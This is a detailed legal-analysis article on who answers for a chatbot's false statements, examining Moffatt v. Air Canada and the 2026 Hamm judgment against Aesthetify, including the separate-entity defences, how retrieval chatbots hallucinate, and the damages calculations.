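# When companies blame the chatbot: how courts and regulators decide who answers for an AI system's false statements

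## What it means for a company to answer for a chatbot

Many companies use website chatbots to answer customers' questions about prices, refunds, appointments or staff. Some of the answers are false. A customer who acts on one may lose money, and a consumer association or regulator may object even if no customer has complained. Courts and regulators then have to decide whether the company is legally responsible for a sentence that none of its employees wrote or read. Several companies have argued that they are not, because the chatbot is in some way separate from them. A separate-entity defence is any argument that the chatbot, rather than the company using it, is responsible for what it said.

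DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares two decisions in which the defence failed. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, awarded damages to a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about refunds. In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled against Aesthetify, which sells cosmetic treatments, over its chatbot's statements about its doctors. The Hamm court was the first to hear the case, and it gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. The judgment was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

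Up to three businesses can be involved in producing one false answer. The deployer offers the chatbot to the public under its own name. The developer builds the underlying AI model. Often a third business, the supplier, configures the chatbot or sells it to the deployer. Aesthetify, a deployer, told the court that a supplier called Curia Consulting had developed, configured and trained the chatbot on its behalf.

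### How a chatbot produces an answer

The simplest chatbots follow a script. A person writes the replies in advance, and a set of rules picks one when the customer's message contains, say, the word "refund". The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, notes in *AI and the Law* (2025) that such rule-based systems give the same output for the same input. If a scripted reply is wrong, someone either wrote it wrong or attached it to the wrong question.

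A language model generates each answer piece by piece instead of choosing from a stock of finished replies. Each piece is a likely continuation of everything before it. The model learns which continuations are likely during training, when software adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts well which words follow which in an enormous body of text. This general training teaches it little about one airline's refund window or one clinic's staff. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills*, a 2026 case study in customer support, points out that companies' routing rules and version-specific policies rarely appear in the text that general-purpose models learn from.

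Deployers therefore usually add retrieval. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the common arrangement, in which the system searches a store of documents for passages that match the customer's question and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its reply from the question and the passages. The store is often a vector database, which represents each passage as a list of numbers so that software can match passages by meaning as well as by wording. If a correct passage exists and the search finds it, retrieval reduces the rate of hallucination (false output that a language model presents as fact) but does not eliminate it.

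Aesthetify's chatbot had such a database. By the company's account, it held only its own web texts and frequently asked questions, and both sides agreed that these made no false claim about the two managing directors, doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. But on 3 April 2025 the chatbot answered "yes" when asked whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In reply to two further questions, it said they were specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist in Germany. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued. Nobody established in court why the chatbot had produced these answers. One plausible explanation is that the website had at some time advertised the genuine specialist titles of other doctors at the practice, so the search could have fetched a passage about them and the model could have applied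 the title to the directors.

Researchers have found several ways for this to happen. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, lists passages that are on the right topic but do not contain the answer, and documents that contradict each other. It also cites an earlier study in which legal research tools that use retrieval hallucinated up to 33% of the time, contrary to their vendors' claims. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) tested support agents for a simulated financial company with about 700 documents, and performance stayed low even when the researchers gave the agents the documents they needed.

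Missing information in company documents is a particular hazard. In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), researchers deleted decisive clauses from otherwise sound company policies, and the builders' support agents lost a median of 15 percentage points in accuracy. One deleted clause named the team responsible for a certain type of request. Without it, the agents should have left the team field alone or handed the ticket on. Agents from six of the seven builders failed every such ticket because they sent the request to a team named only in a retired note and told the customer it had gone there. Training may partly explain this, since current methods can reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, according to work reviewed in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026).

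Outdated pages did no damage in the same benchmark, because the document collection was small enough that the builders could read all of it and discard what was old. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) deals with systems that must use search to pick out a few documents. If the search returns only a superseded version, the system reports old information as fact.

Proving that its documents were correct therefore doesn't prove that a deployer had reason to expect correct answers. Aesthetify also had some control over its chatbot. After the association complained, the company stopped the false answers by having an instruction added to answer neutrally whenever a question contained "Facharzt", the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that suppressed the word in replies.

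### The legal ideas

A legal person is a human being or an organisation that can have rights and duties, own assets and be sued. If a bakery trades as a company, the company owns the oven and owes the rent. A customer who breaks a tooth on a stone in the bread sues the company, because the oven is not a legal person and cannot be sued.

A company cannot speak or act by itself, so the law needs rules for which statements and acts count as the company's own. Lawyers call this attribution. For example, when a ticket machine displays a fare of £12, passengers and courts treat it as the railway's fare, even though no employee quoted it.

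A legal agent is a person with authority to act for another, the principal, and to bind that principal. If a garage authorizes a buyer to bid at an auction, the garage has to pay for the car the buyer wins. The term "AI agent" comes from computing and means an AI system that takes actions such as booking, buying or sending messages, with no implication of legal agency. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the law should treat such systems as agents of whoever deploys them, as it treats a human agent who signs contracts in a company's name. This is a policy proposal, and a court can hold a company to its chatbot's words without adopting it.

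Vicarious liability makes one person answer for a wrong that another has committed. If a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist on the job, the driver's employer must pay, however careful the employer was in hiring and training. English law probably does not extend this to chatbots. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement does not bind any court. Tom Whittaker, a lawyer in the expert group behind it, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that vicarious liability needs a wrongdoer who is a legal person. An AI system is not one, so no one can be vicariously liable for the system itself, though an employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who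 misuses AI. For the chatbot's own output, the claimant needs a direct claim against the company. According to the statement, a company that has presented a chatbot as communicating on its behalf will generally be liable for negligent misrepresentation (carelessly making a false statement that someone reasonably relies on and suffers a loss as a result).

Liability rules also differ in whether the defendant must have been at fault. Under a fault rule, the claimant must show carelessness or intent. A shopkeeper who leaves spilled oil on the floor all morning is liable to a customer who slips, but one who mops it up promptly may not be. Strict liability requires neither carelessness nor intent, so the maker of a kettle that catches fire must pay even if its factory followed every sensible procedure. DLA Piper suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may be signs that courts are in effect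 holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements on the companies' own websites. That may accurately describe the outcomes, but the Canadian tribunal applied a fault rule and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care.

### Four versions of the defence

A company's boldest argument is that the chatbot is a separate entity that answers for itself. In *Moffatt*, the Civil Resolution Tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting this, though the phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's paraphrase. Taken literally, the argument would leave a customer with a valid complaint but no one to sue, because current AI systems have no legal personality and, as the Law Commission explains, therefore cannot be sued or prosecuted. Even if a court entered judgment against a chatbot, the customer could collect nothing because the chatbot has no assets. The money it helps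 earn goes to the deployer, and the computers it runs on belong to the deployer or another company.

In its order against Aesthetify, the Hamm court threatened the company with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, or detention of its managing directors. Such a threat works because the company has assets and people in charge. A legislature could in principle make AI systems legal persons, but it would then have to give them funds to pay with. One objection the Law Commission lists is that developers might use such systems as "liability shields".

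The argument that a chatbot is separate from the company has another weakness, because employers answer for their employees even though employees are legal persons in their own right. Schneier and Sanders point out that a company would be liable for inaccuracies in what its human writers wrote, and that a different rule for AI would reward companies for replacing those writers.

A more modest argument is that the chatbot is a third party whose misconduct the company merely failed to prevent. The company would then be like the operator of an online marketplace, who under German competition law does not automatically answer for every dishonest seller but must take possible and reasonable steps to limit the risk that sellers break the law. Aesthetify invoked this lighter duty and said it could not have foreseen the false answers. The argument would limit the company's responsibility to supervision,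 but it works only if someone else committed the wrong, and the Hamm judges held that a company's own chatbot is not a third party.

Aesthetify's autonomy argument was that its chatbot worked from statistical probabilities and nobody directed its individual replies, so no human decision lay behind them. The first two points are largely true of any language model, but how much the argument helps a company depends on the type of legal claim. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors without human review and makes false statements to win their money. English criminal law punishes certain false statements to investors only if the maker knew they were false or was reckless about it. Even if the statements count as the company's, a prosecutor may struggle to prove knowledge or recklessness. Autonomy helps the company less in an ordinary negligence claim. A defendant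 need not have foreseen exactly how the harm would come about, and the Commission remarks that with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected". A company that took all reasonable precautions could still avoid liability, because it would not have been careless.

The most familiar defence is to blame the supplier or the developer, and the law does sometimes hold a producer liable instead of the business that dealt with the customer. The Law Commission gives the example of *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the classic negligence case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, in which the producer was liable and the retailer was not. A chatbot is different because its false answer goes out under the deployer's name, while a café that sells a sealed bottle has made no false statement about it. The customer has usually never heard of the supplier and has no contract with it. Suing the developer may not help either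 because, on Whittaker's summary, developers of general-purpose models are in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of them.

German unfair competition law makes a business answer for the contractors it uses, and the Hamm court applied that rule to Aesthetify's IT supplier. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority took a similar position in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). According to the law firm Ashurst's summary, a business is responsible for its AI agent as it is for an employee, even if a third party designed or provided the agent. The business may still recover its loss from the supplier if their contract allows it, but the customer does not have to wait for that separate dispute.

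### The order of questions

A judge in a chatbot case first has to decide whose statement it was. If it was the company's, the judge then has to decide which legal claim fits, which determines what else the claimant must prove. A customer who sues for negligent misrepresentation has to show carelessness, reasonable reliance and loss. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which had not relied on the chatbot's answers or lost anything, sued under the rules against misleading commercial practices, where it was enough that the answers were likely to deceive consumers and influence their choices.

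The third issue is the company's defences. A company that failed to avoid attribution by arguing that its chatbot was autonomous may recast that argument as a claim that it took reasonable care, if liability requires fault. It may also argue that users should have known not to rely on the chatbot. Aesthetify argued that the public knows chatbots make errors and checks their answers. The Hamm judges knew of no such general experience, and added that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted chatbots.

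The remedy depends on the claim. The passenger in *Moffatt* had overpaid for two flights and received compensation. The German association wanted to stop the false titles and obtained an injunction, plus €260 for the cost of its warning letter.

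## Moffatt v. Air Canada from complaint to damages

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that customers who needed to travel immediately, or had "already travelled", could get the reduced rate by completing a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt later gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal a screenshot of this answer.

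The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the website, headed "Bereavement travel". The chatbot's answer was wrong under the policy on that page, because the airline did not accept requests once the travel was complete.

Moffatt booked a one-way flight to Toronto that day for $794.98 and, on 16 November, a flight home for $845.38 (all sums are in Canadian dollars). Moffatt also phoned the airline on 11 November to ask how large the discount might be, and recalled an employee quoting about $380 for each flight. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned whether a passenger could apply for the discount afterwards.

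Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on 17 November, a day before flying home, and spent nearly three months emailing the airline. On 5 February 2023, Moffatt sent the airline the screenshot. Three days later, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides could not agree on a refund, and Moffatt claimed $880 at the tribunal.

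### The five elements

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal claim. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated Moffatt's statement that they had relied on the chatbot as an allegation of negligent misrepresentation. Rivers took the test from *Queen v. Cognos*, a 1993 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada. The claimant must show that

- the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care for that person's interests;
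- the defendant's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- the defendant made it negligently;
- the claimant reasonably relied on it;
- the reliance caused a loss.

Moffatt had to prove all of this on the balance of probabilities, which means "more likely than not".

Rivers found in one sentence that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was a service provider and Moffatt was its customer. The airline therefore had to take reasonable care that what it told Moffatt was accurate and not misleading. There was also little dispute that the chatbot's answer was false, given the linked page and the representative's admission.

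The finding of negligence is the weakest part of the decision. Rivers found that the airline had been careless about the accuracy of its chatbot because it had not explained why its bereavement page was inherently more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. These are good reasons to think Moffatt could trust the chatbot, but they don't show that the airline did anything careless, such as failing to compare the chatbot's replies with its fare rules. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, made much the same criticism in a comment on the case. He suggested that Air Canada might have explained how it trained and tested the chatbot and argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent, and he suspected that future cases would focus on this.

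The result is still defensible on the facts, because Air Canada had published the correct rule itself and offered no evidence that anyone had checked the chatbot against it. But a company that produced records of its testing would present a different case, and *Moffatt* gives almost no guidance on how much testing is enough.

Rivers accepted that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot's answer and found this reasonable, because Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. Rivers therefore rejected the airline's argument about the linked page. On loss, Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. Moffatt had asked about the discount before booking and pursued it diligently afterwards, which fitted that account.

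### What Air Canada argued

The airline's attempt to disown the chatbot takes up one short paragraph of the decision, number 27. Rivers records Air Canada's argument that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and notes that the airline did not explain why it believed this. Rivers then sums up the argument in the case's famous phrase, writing that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own ...", and calls this "a remarkable submission".

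Nothing in the decision shows that Air Canada itself called the chatbot a "separate legal entity", though many reports say it did. Language Log's *Legally binding hallucinations* reproduces a press report in which the airline "said" this. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) likewise puts the phrase in quotation marks as part of Air Canada's defence. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) attributes to the tribunal a quoted sentence that is not in the decision. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more careful and give the defence in the airline's own terms.

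The two formulations make different claims. If an airline is not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives tell customers, it is not liable for what its call-centre staff tell them either, and few people would accept that. Rivers's version is narrower and perhaps more charitable, because it at least gives a reason for treating a chatbot differently from an employee.

Air Canada may have taken its argument from its tariff, the published conditions on which it carries passengers, which contains a similar phrase. Under rule 5(J) of Air Canada's *Domestic Tariff* (2024), no "agent, servant or representative" of the airline has authority to alter, modify or waive the tariff or the contract of carriage. That edition is from April 2024, but the airline had last revised rule 5 in June 2020, so the clause was probably in force when Moffatt booked. If the argument did come from the tariff,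 Air Canada was making the ordinary contractual point that nothing the chatbot wrote could change the fare rules, which requires no view on whether a chatbot is a legal entity.

Barry Allan, a law academic at the University of Otago, wondered whether the airline had instead based its argument on defamation cases involving Google. Courts in England, and Allan thought also in Canada, had held that Google was not responsible in defamation for search results it produced without human intervention. Neither explanation appears in the decision, and both are guesses.

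Rivers answered the argument briefly, saying that a chatbot is interactive but still part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline is responsible for all the information there, whether it comes from "a static page or a chatbot". This reasoning depends on whose website it was, so it does not require a theory of agency or any finding about how the chatbot worked.

Air Canada would probably have lost even if the chatbot had been a separate person, because of apparent authority. Under this rule, someone who makes another person look authorised to act for them is bound by what that person does within the apparent limits. Hoyle (2024), an English barrister, explained in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email discussion among private-law specialists, that Air Canada gave the chatbot apparent authority to answer customers' questions by putting it on the airline's website, just as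 it would with an employee answering through a live chat window.

### What Air Canada failed to prove

Air Canada also relied on terms in its tariff but described them without filing the relevant pages. Rivers wrote that "a sophisticated litigant" should know to file them, and held that the airline had not proved a contractual defence.

The pages might not have saved Air Canada. Rule 110, which the airline had last revised in June 2018, requires passengers to buy a bereavement ticket before travelling and to supply proof of the death before the airline issues it. This would have shown that Moffatt applied too late for both flights. (The wording of the linked page was less clear-cut, since Moffatt had not yet flown home on 17 November, but Rivers did not go into this.) But Rule 110 would also have shown that the chatbot misdescribed the policy. Rule 5(J) would have been a better answer to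 a claim that the chatbot had changed the contract than to Moffatt's claim, which, as Rivers framed it, was that a careless statement had led them to buy the tickets. Kelvin Low, another participant in the email discussion, asked whether the unseen terms would survive scrutiny against a consumer in Canada, a question Rivers never had to decide.

The second gap concerned the price. Moffatt's only evidence of the bereavement fare was the $380 figure from the phone call. Air Canada was in the best position to give the true fare, but it filed only a standard-form denial of "each and every" allegation. Rivers therefore drew an adverse inference (an assumption that a party withheld evidence because it would not have helped its case) and accepted the $380 figure. To fill this gap, Air Canada needed its own pricing records for November 2022. The tariff would not have been enough, because it offers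 reduced fares "subject to availability" and lists no amounts.

Air Canada also provided no information about what kind of chatbot it was. Rivers could only describe chatbots in general and note that the two sides implicitly agreed that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee. The airline therefore had no evidence that it had been careful, and nobody else to blame. *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?* (2024), published a week after the decision, points out that Air Canada denied responsibility for the chatbot without identifying who was responsible instead.

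The same commentary describes a more determined defence, assuming that Air Canada had bought an AI platform from a supplier. The airline could have brought the supplier into the case and asked it to cover some or all of any award. The supplier would presumably have replied that the platform was sound and that Air Canada had trained the chatbot badly. Both would have needed technical evidence about the training. Moffatt would probably have added the supplier as a defendant, and the court would then have faced the question of whether a chatbot supplier owes a duty of care to its customers' customers, which Ontario's courts had not decided. Few companies would do all this over a claim of less than $1,000.

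After the decision, an Air Canada spokesperson said that the chatbot was "developed before generative AI capabilities" became available, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. The magazine concluded that the chatbot was not AI-driven, but the quoted words exclude only generative AI, not older kinds of machine learning. In 2023, the airline's chief information officer, Mel Crocker, had described the chatbot to the Globe and Mail as an AI "experiment".

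Writers have treated the case as an example of a language model's error. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) uses it to show that a system can generate false information even after retrieving correct documents. No evidence before the tribunal supports that description. Desai and Riedl note that many chatbots are scripted. If Air Canada's was, carelessness is easier to infer than from a generated answer, because someone wrote the sentence about 90 days or left it in place after the policy changed.

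### How $880 became $812.02

Damages here are meant to put the claimant in the position they would have been in without the false statement. Rivers measured them as the difference between the price Moffatt paid and the market value of the flights at the time, and treated the bereavement fare as the market value.

The award is a little hard to reconcile with the finding that Moffatt would not have flown at full price. Without the false answer, Moffatt might have stayed at home or applied for the discount before booking and received it. The award fits the second possibility, but Rivers did not explain the choice. Moffatt received roughly the discount the chatbot had described.

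Moffatt had treated $380 as the full price of each flight, taxes included, for a total of $760. Rivers disagreed because the original tickets had included taxes, security charges and airport fees on top of the fare, and a bereavement ticket would have included them too. Adding these charges to the bereavement price cut the award by more than $200.

| | Vancouver–Toronto, paid | Vancouver–Toronto, reduced | Toronto–Vancouver, paid | Toronto–Vancouver, reduced |
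|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | $695.00 | $380.00 | $681.00 | $380.00 |
| Fixed charges | $62.12 | $62.12 | $67.12 | $67.12 |
| Sales tax | $37.86 | $22.11 | $97.26 | $58.13 |
| Total given in the decision | $794.98 | $474.23 | $845.38 | $505.25 |
| Actual sum of the items | $794.98 | $464.23 | $845.38 | $505.25 |

Rivers calculated that Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 and should have paid $979.48, so the damages were $650.88. Interest from 17 November 2022 added $36.14 and the tribunal's fees added $125, for a total of $812.02, which Air Canada had to pay within 14 days. The airline also asked to deduct a $200 coupon it had offered as a gesture of goodwill. Rivers refused because Moffatt said they had not accepted the coupon and the airline had no evidence otherwise.

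These figures contain two $10 errors, both of which reduced Moffatt's damages. The two tickets cost $1,640.36 together, and the items in the reduced Vancouver–Toronto fare add up to $464.23. With the sums corrected, the damages would have been $670.88. Rivers also treated Moffatt's correct subtraction as an error, changing the result from $880.36 to $870.36.

### How much weight the decision carries

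*Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?* compares the Civil Resolution Tribunal to Ontario's Small Claims Court. The tribunal is meant to resolve disputes quickly, cheaply and informally, and it can accept evidence that a court would not admit. Rivers decided Moffatt's claim on written submissions, without an oral hearing. A claimant can file the tribunal's order with the Provincial Court of British Columbia and enforce it like an order of that court. Filing helps the claimant collect the money but does not make the tribunal's reasoning binding on other courts. Air Canada said it would comply with the decision, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents.

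The forum may also explain why the arguments were thin. An employee represented Air Canada, and Daly (2024) noted in the email discussion that under this tribunal's general rule, lawyers do not represent the parties. Steve Hedley, who started the discussion, called Moffatt a low-level decision in which the problem was "only rather superficially analyzed", but he expected many similar cases to follow.

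Some later writers give the decision more authority than that. *The Narrative Continuity Test* says the case established "a significant legal precedent". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) presents it as a direct refusal to treat an AI system as a separate entity. Rivers did reject that idea, but had no evidence that the system was AI and heard no reasons to treat it as a separate entity.

Sookman regards the decision as a small extension of older law on programmed computers. In 1972, for example, a US federal appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. A British Columbia judge later adopted a passage from Sookman's textbook in a case between Century 21 and Rogers Communications. The passage describes a computer program as a tool of whoever employs it. After learning that Air Canada's chatbot reportedly did not use AI, Sookman added that the decision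 does not show how the law will treat chatbots that do.

That is fair about negligence, since what counts as reasonable care depends on how a system produces its answers and what its operator could have done to catch the false ones. It seems too pessimistic about attribution. Rivers held Air Canada responsible because the information was on its website, and that reason applies equally to scripted and generated replies. Low made the same point in the email discussion, saying that a company may use whatever technology it likes to make statements, "deterministic or stochastic", but should expect to be liable if those statements turn out to be misrepresentations.

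*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* draws a different lesson from the case, that a company cannot assume it is safe just because its chatbot has no power to act. Air Canada's chatbot only supplied information and did not issue a refund or change a booking.

Lawyers elsewhere have also taken an interest in the decision. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (October 2026) use it as their example in asking whether a company can be responsible for its chatbot's misleading statements. A South African court would be free to adopt Rivers's reasoning or ignore it.

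## Deciding whose statement it is

Rivers held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's answer in a few lines, reasoning that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm spent several pages on the same issue in its judgment of 12 May 2026 against Aesthetify (I-4 UKl 3/25), the fullest treatment any court has given it. Unlike Air Canada, Aesthetify had explained why it thought the chatbot's words were not its own.

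Higher regional courts in Germany mostly hear appeals. The Hamm court was the first to hear this case because a statute sends this type of consumer-protection claim straight to that level, as the law firm Härting explains. The judgment therefore comes from a senior court, but no higher court is known to have reviewed its reasoning.

### Three questions about two doctors

The user who received the three false answers on 3 April 2025 first asked Aesthetify's chatbot whether the two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then which specialist title they held, and finally just whether they were specialists. The chatbot gave the directors a different title each time, twice praised their expertise and experience, and ended every answer by offering an appointment.

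A *Facharzt*, or specialist, has completed recognised further training in a field and passed an examination. Neither director has completed such training in any field.

Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent a warning letter a week later. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once and then had it reworked, with the new instruction and the word filter. On 23 April, it admitted that the answers were false and called them a "regrettable technical oversight". But it refused to sign the undertaking the association had drafted, a promise to stop making the claims and to pay a penalty if it repeated them. German courts presume that someone who has broken competition law once may do so again, and normally only a promise backed by a penalty removes that presumption. Härting advises companies to act swiftly when they receive such a demand. Aesthetify repaired the chatbot quickly but still lost because it had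 not signed the promise.

In court, the company argued that the chatbot was autonomous. It also said the system was opaque, so nobody could establish whether a false answer came from the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination of these. In its defence, the company also pointed out that its source texts were correct and that a contractor, Curia Consulting, had helped build the chatbot.

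The association could not inspect the chatbot, so it declined to admit what Aesthetify said about the system's autonomy and the contractor. The judges did not settle these points. They assumed the chatbot was as autonomous as Aesthetify said and still ruled against the company, so better technical evidence of autonomy would probably not have changed the result.

The association sued Aesthetify GmbH, a limited company, and the order binds that company. Some reports name the wrong defendant. The headline of DLA Piper's article says the court held "doctors liable", and the OECD's *German Court Holds Doctors Liable for AI Chatbot's False Medical Claims* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, repeats the mistake. The order names the two doctors as the people the company may not call specialists, and as the managing directors a court could detain if the company disobeyed. The judges attributed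 the chatbot's answers to the company and did not have to decide whether a director is personally liable for them.

### A technical means under the company's control

German unfair competition law prohibits misleading commercial acts. The statute defines a commercial act as a person's conduct that favours a business and is directly connected with selling its goods or services. The chatbot praised the doctors and offered appointments, so the connection with sales was clear. The dispute was over whether the chatbot's answers were the company's conduct.

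The judges read "conduct" broadly, to cover whatever people do, say or fail to do, including by technical means. In their view, it makes no difference that software rather than a person generates the information a user asks for.

The judges then considered whether Aesthetify controlled the chatbot. Nobody disputed that the company was responsible for running it on its website. The judges found that Aesthetify also had decisive influence over how the chatbot communicated with the public. They reasoned that the company could give it targeted instructions, since it had the chatbot reprogrammed without difficulty to stop giving false answers about specialist titles.

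Aesthetify had described the chatbot as working autonomously within the "field of activity" set for it. The judges counted this description against the company because Aesthetify itself set that field. They concluded that the chatbot was merely a technical means for the company to communicate with potential patients, and that the company had sufficient control over it.

The judges accepted that nobody could trace an individual answer to a human decision, or follow from outside how the chatbot had reached it. They attributed the answers to the company because it and its contractor had decided to use the chatbot, configured as it was, on the website. This also answered the argument about unknown causes, because if the relevant human decision is to deploy the chatbot, a court can attribute a false answer to the company without knowing which technical fault produced it.

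The Hamm judges relied on a 2021 decision of the Federal Court of Justice about an online contract generator (I ZR 113/20). The generator assembled contracts from users' inputs, and the Federal Court treated this as an act of the company behind the software, even though no human took part in producing any individual contract. That decision concerned the German statute on legal services, so the Hamm judges were applying its reasoning to a different area of law.

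They acknowledged that the analogy was imperfect. People had written the generator's text in advance, and the software selected and combined it, whereas a chatbot may compose sentences nobody has written. The judges replied that in both cases software handled the query entirely by itself, and that the chatbot also drew on material supplied to it.

The comparison with a contract generator does show that a company can act through software without approving each output, but it is less helpful on foresight. The generator's operator could find any mistake before a customer did by reading every stored passage, whereas Aesthetify could have read every text in its database without finding the false titles, because they were not there. For the same reason, the chatbot's reliance on supplied material adds little support for the holding. The holding is easier to defend on the company's control and its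 decision to use the chatbot than on the comparison.

Commentators agree that correct source texts are no defence under this reasoning. In a comment in Eckert (2026), *Liability for AI*, the German lawyer Marian Klingebiel concludes that a company that uses a chatbot on its website bears the risk of hallucination, at least in unfair competition law.

The judges added that their reading fits the EU directive on unfair commercial practices, which covers "any act, omission, course of conduct or representation" by a trader. The judgment is of some interest outside Germany because other member states have to apply the same definition. Their courts can read it differently unless the Court of Justice of the European Union rules on it.

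### Why the lighter duty did not apply

The lighter duty of a marketplace operator, which Aesthetify also invoked, applies only where there is a serious risk that someone else will break competition law. The judges saw no third party here, because Aesthetify had broken the law itself through its chatbot.

Barry Allan had guessed that search-engine cases lay behind Air Canada's argument. Aesthetify's other precedent was such a case, a 2013 decision of the Federal Court of Justice about autocomplete suggestions that infringed someone's personality rights (VI ZR 269/12). In cases like this, German courts use the concept of an interferer (*Störer*), which can cover anyone who willingly contributes to an infringement and could legally have prevented it. A direct interferer causes the infringement by its own conduct. An indirect interferer contributes to someone else's infringement, and usually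 has to stop only if it has failed to make checks that a court could reasonably expect of it.

The Hamm judges answered that the Federal Court no longer applies interferer liability to unfair competition. They also found that Aesthetify would lose even if it were right about the law.

Under either rule Aesthetify preferred, a company only has to take precautions that are possible and reasonable. A court weighs the danger and the importance of the threatened interest against the effort of prevention and the company's commercial interest. Borrowing from the autocomplete decision, the judges first noted that Aesthetify was not a purely technical and passive intermediary. It processed users' questions in its own program and issued the results as its own answers.

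The judges then explained why the company should have seen the error coming. People considering cosmetic surgery want to know whether their doctor is a specialist, partly because the media have reported on botched procedures for years. Aesthetify evidently knew this, because its website advertised the specialist titles of other doctors at the practice. The company denied this in its defence of July 2025 but conceded it eight days before the hearing. The two directors were also its public faces, with their own reality show, according to DLA Piper. A careful business would have expected patients to ask about the directors' qualifications and realised that the chatbot might hallucinate an answer. Since the later repair had been easy, the judges thought it reasonable to expect the same precaution before launch, particularly in health care, where they apply strict standards. They left open whether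 a leading question from the user would have changed the result.

This reasoning is more persuasive than the comparison with the contract generator, and it requires less of companies. The judges were concerned with a question any prospective patient might ask, on a subject Aesthetify used in its own advertising. Härting is right that a company can hardly foresee every answer its chatbot might give, but a few test questions before launch might well have exposed this problem. However, a language model can answer correctly in a test and wrongly a week later.

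Using a contractor did not relieve Aesthetify of responsibility. Under section 8(2) of the Unfair Competition Act, a business answers for its contractors. The judges applied this rule both to the decision to use the chatbot and to the failure to foresee the error. If Curia Consulting should have realised that the chatbot might invent a title, Aesthetify had to answer for that failure as well. A company therefore can't avoid responsibility by showing that only its contractor understood the system.

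The main holding and the fallback would lead to different results for a less predictable error. If the chatbot had answered a question about parking by inventing an award for one of the directors, the claim would still be the company's own statement under the main holding. But the company could plausibly argue under the fallback's lighter duty that no reasonable precaution would have caught the error.

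### The order and a possible appeal

The court issued three prohibitions, one for each title. Aesthetify may not describe its directors to consumers as the chatbot did, but the order does not require it to make the chatbot accurate in general. The company wanted exceptions in case the two directors later qualified as plastic surgeons. The association's request already contained such an exception for the genuine title, and the judges refused to add one for the two invented titles. They said a claimant does not have to show an infringer how to stay within the law.

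The judgment imposed no fine. The fine of up to €250,000 and the detention of managing directors, for up to six months or two years in total for repeated breaches, are maximum penalties for future culpable breaches. The association did not have to prove fault to obtain the injunction, but fault is necessary for a fine. If the chatbot invented a specialist title again despite serious precautions, Aesthetify could argue that it was not to blame, but it could no longer say that it had no warning.

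Aesthetify had to pay the €260 for the warning letter, plus interest and the costs of the case. The association may enforce each prohibition before the judgment becomes final if it provides security of €10,000.

According to CMS, the judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the case raises new legal questions about attributing a chatbot's false information. DLA Piper wrote in June 2026 that the case "remains on appeal", but permission to appeal does not show that anyone filed one, and no filing or docket number at the Federal Court had come to light as of December 2026. A party normally has one month from receiving the full written judgment to file, so by then the judgment was probably either final or pending before the Federal Court. That court would review the law and take no new evidence about how the chatbot worked. It could reject the control test and still uphold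 the injunction on the ground that the error was foreseeable and easy to prevent.

Klingebiel suggests that the principle may extend beyond unfair competition, for example to false personal data and to wrong information about prices or delivery. Its extension to damages is less certain, because many damages claims require fault and this injunction did not. Eckert expects Swiss courts to reach a similar conclusion under the Swiss unfair competition statute, and says that companies must choose an AI tool carefully, organise its use properly and monitor its output. A company that fulfilled these duties of care might defeat a negligence claim, but under the main holding in Hamm its care would not prevent an injunction.

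### Earlier cases on computer error

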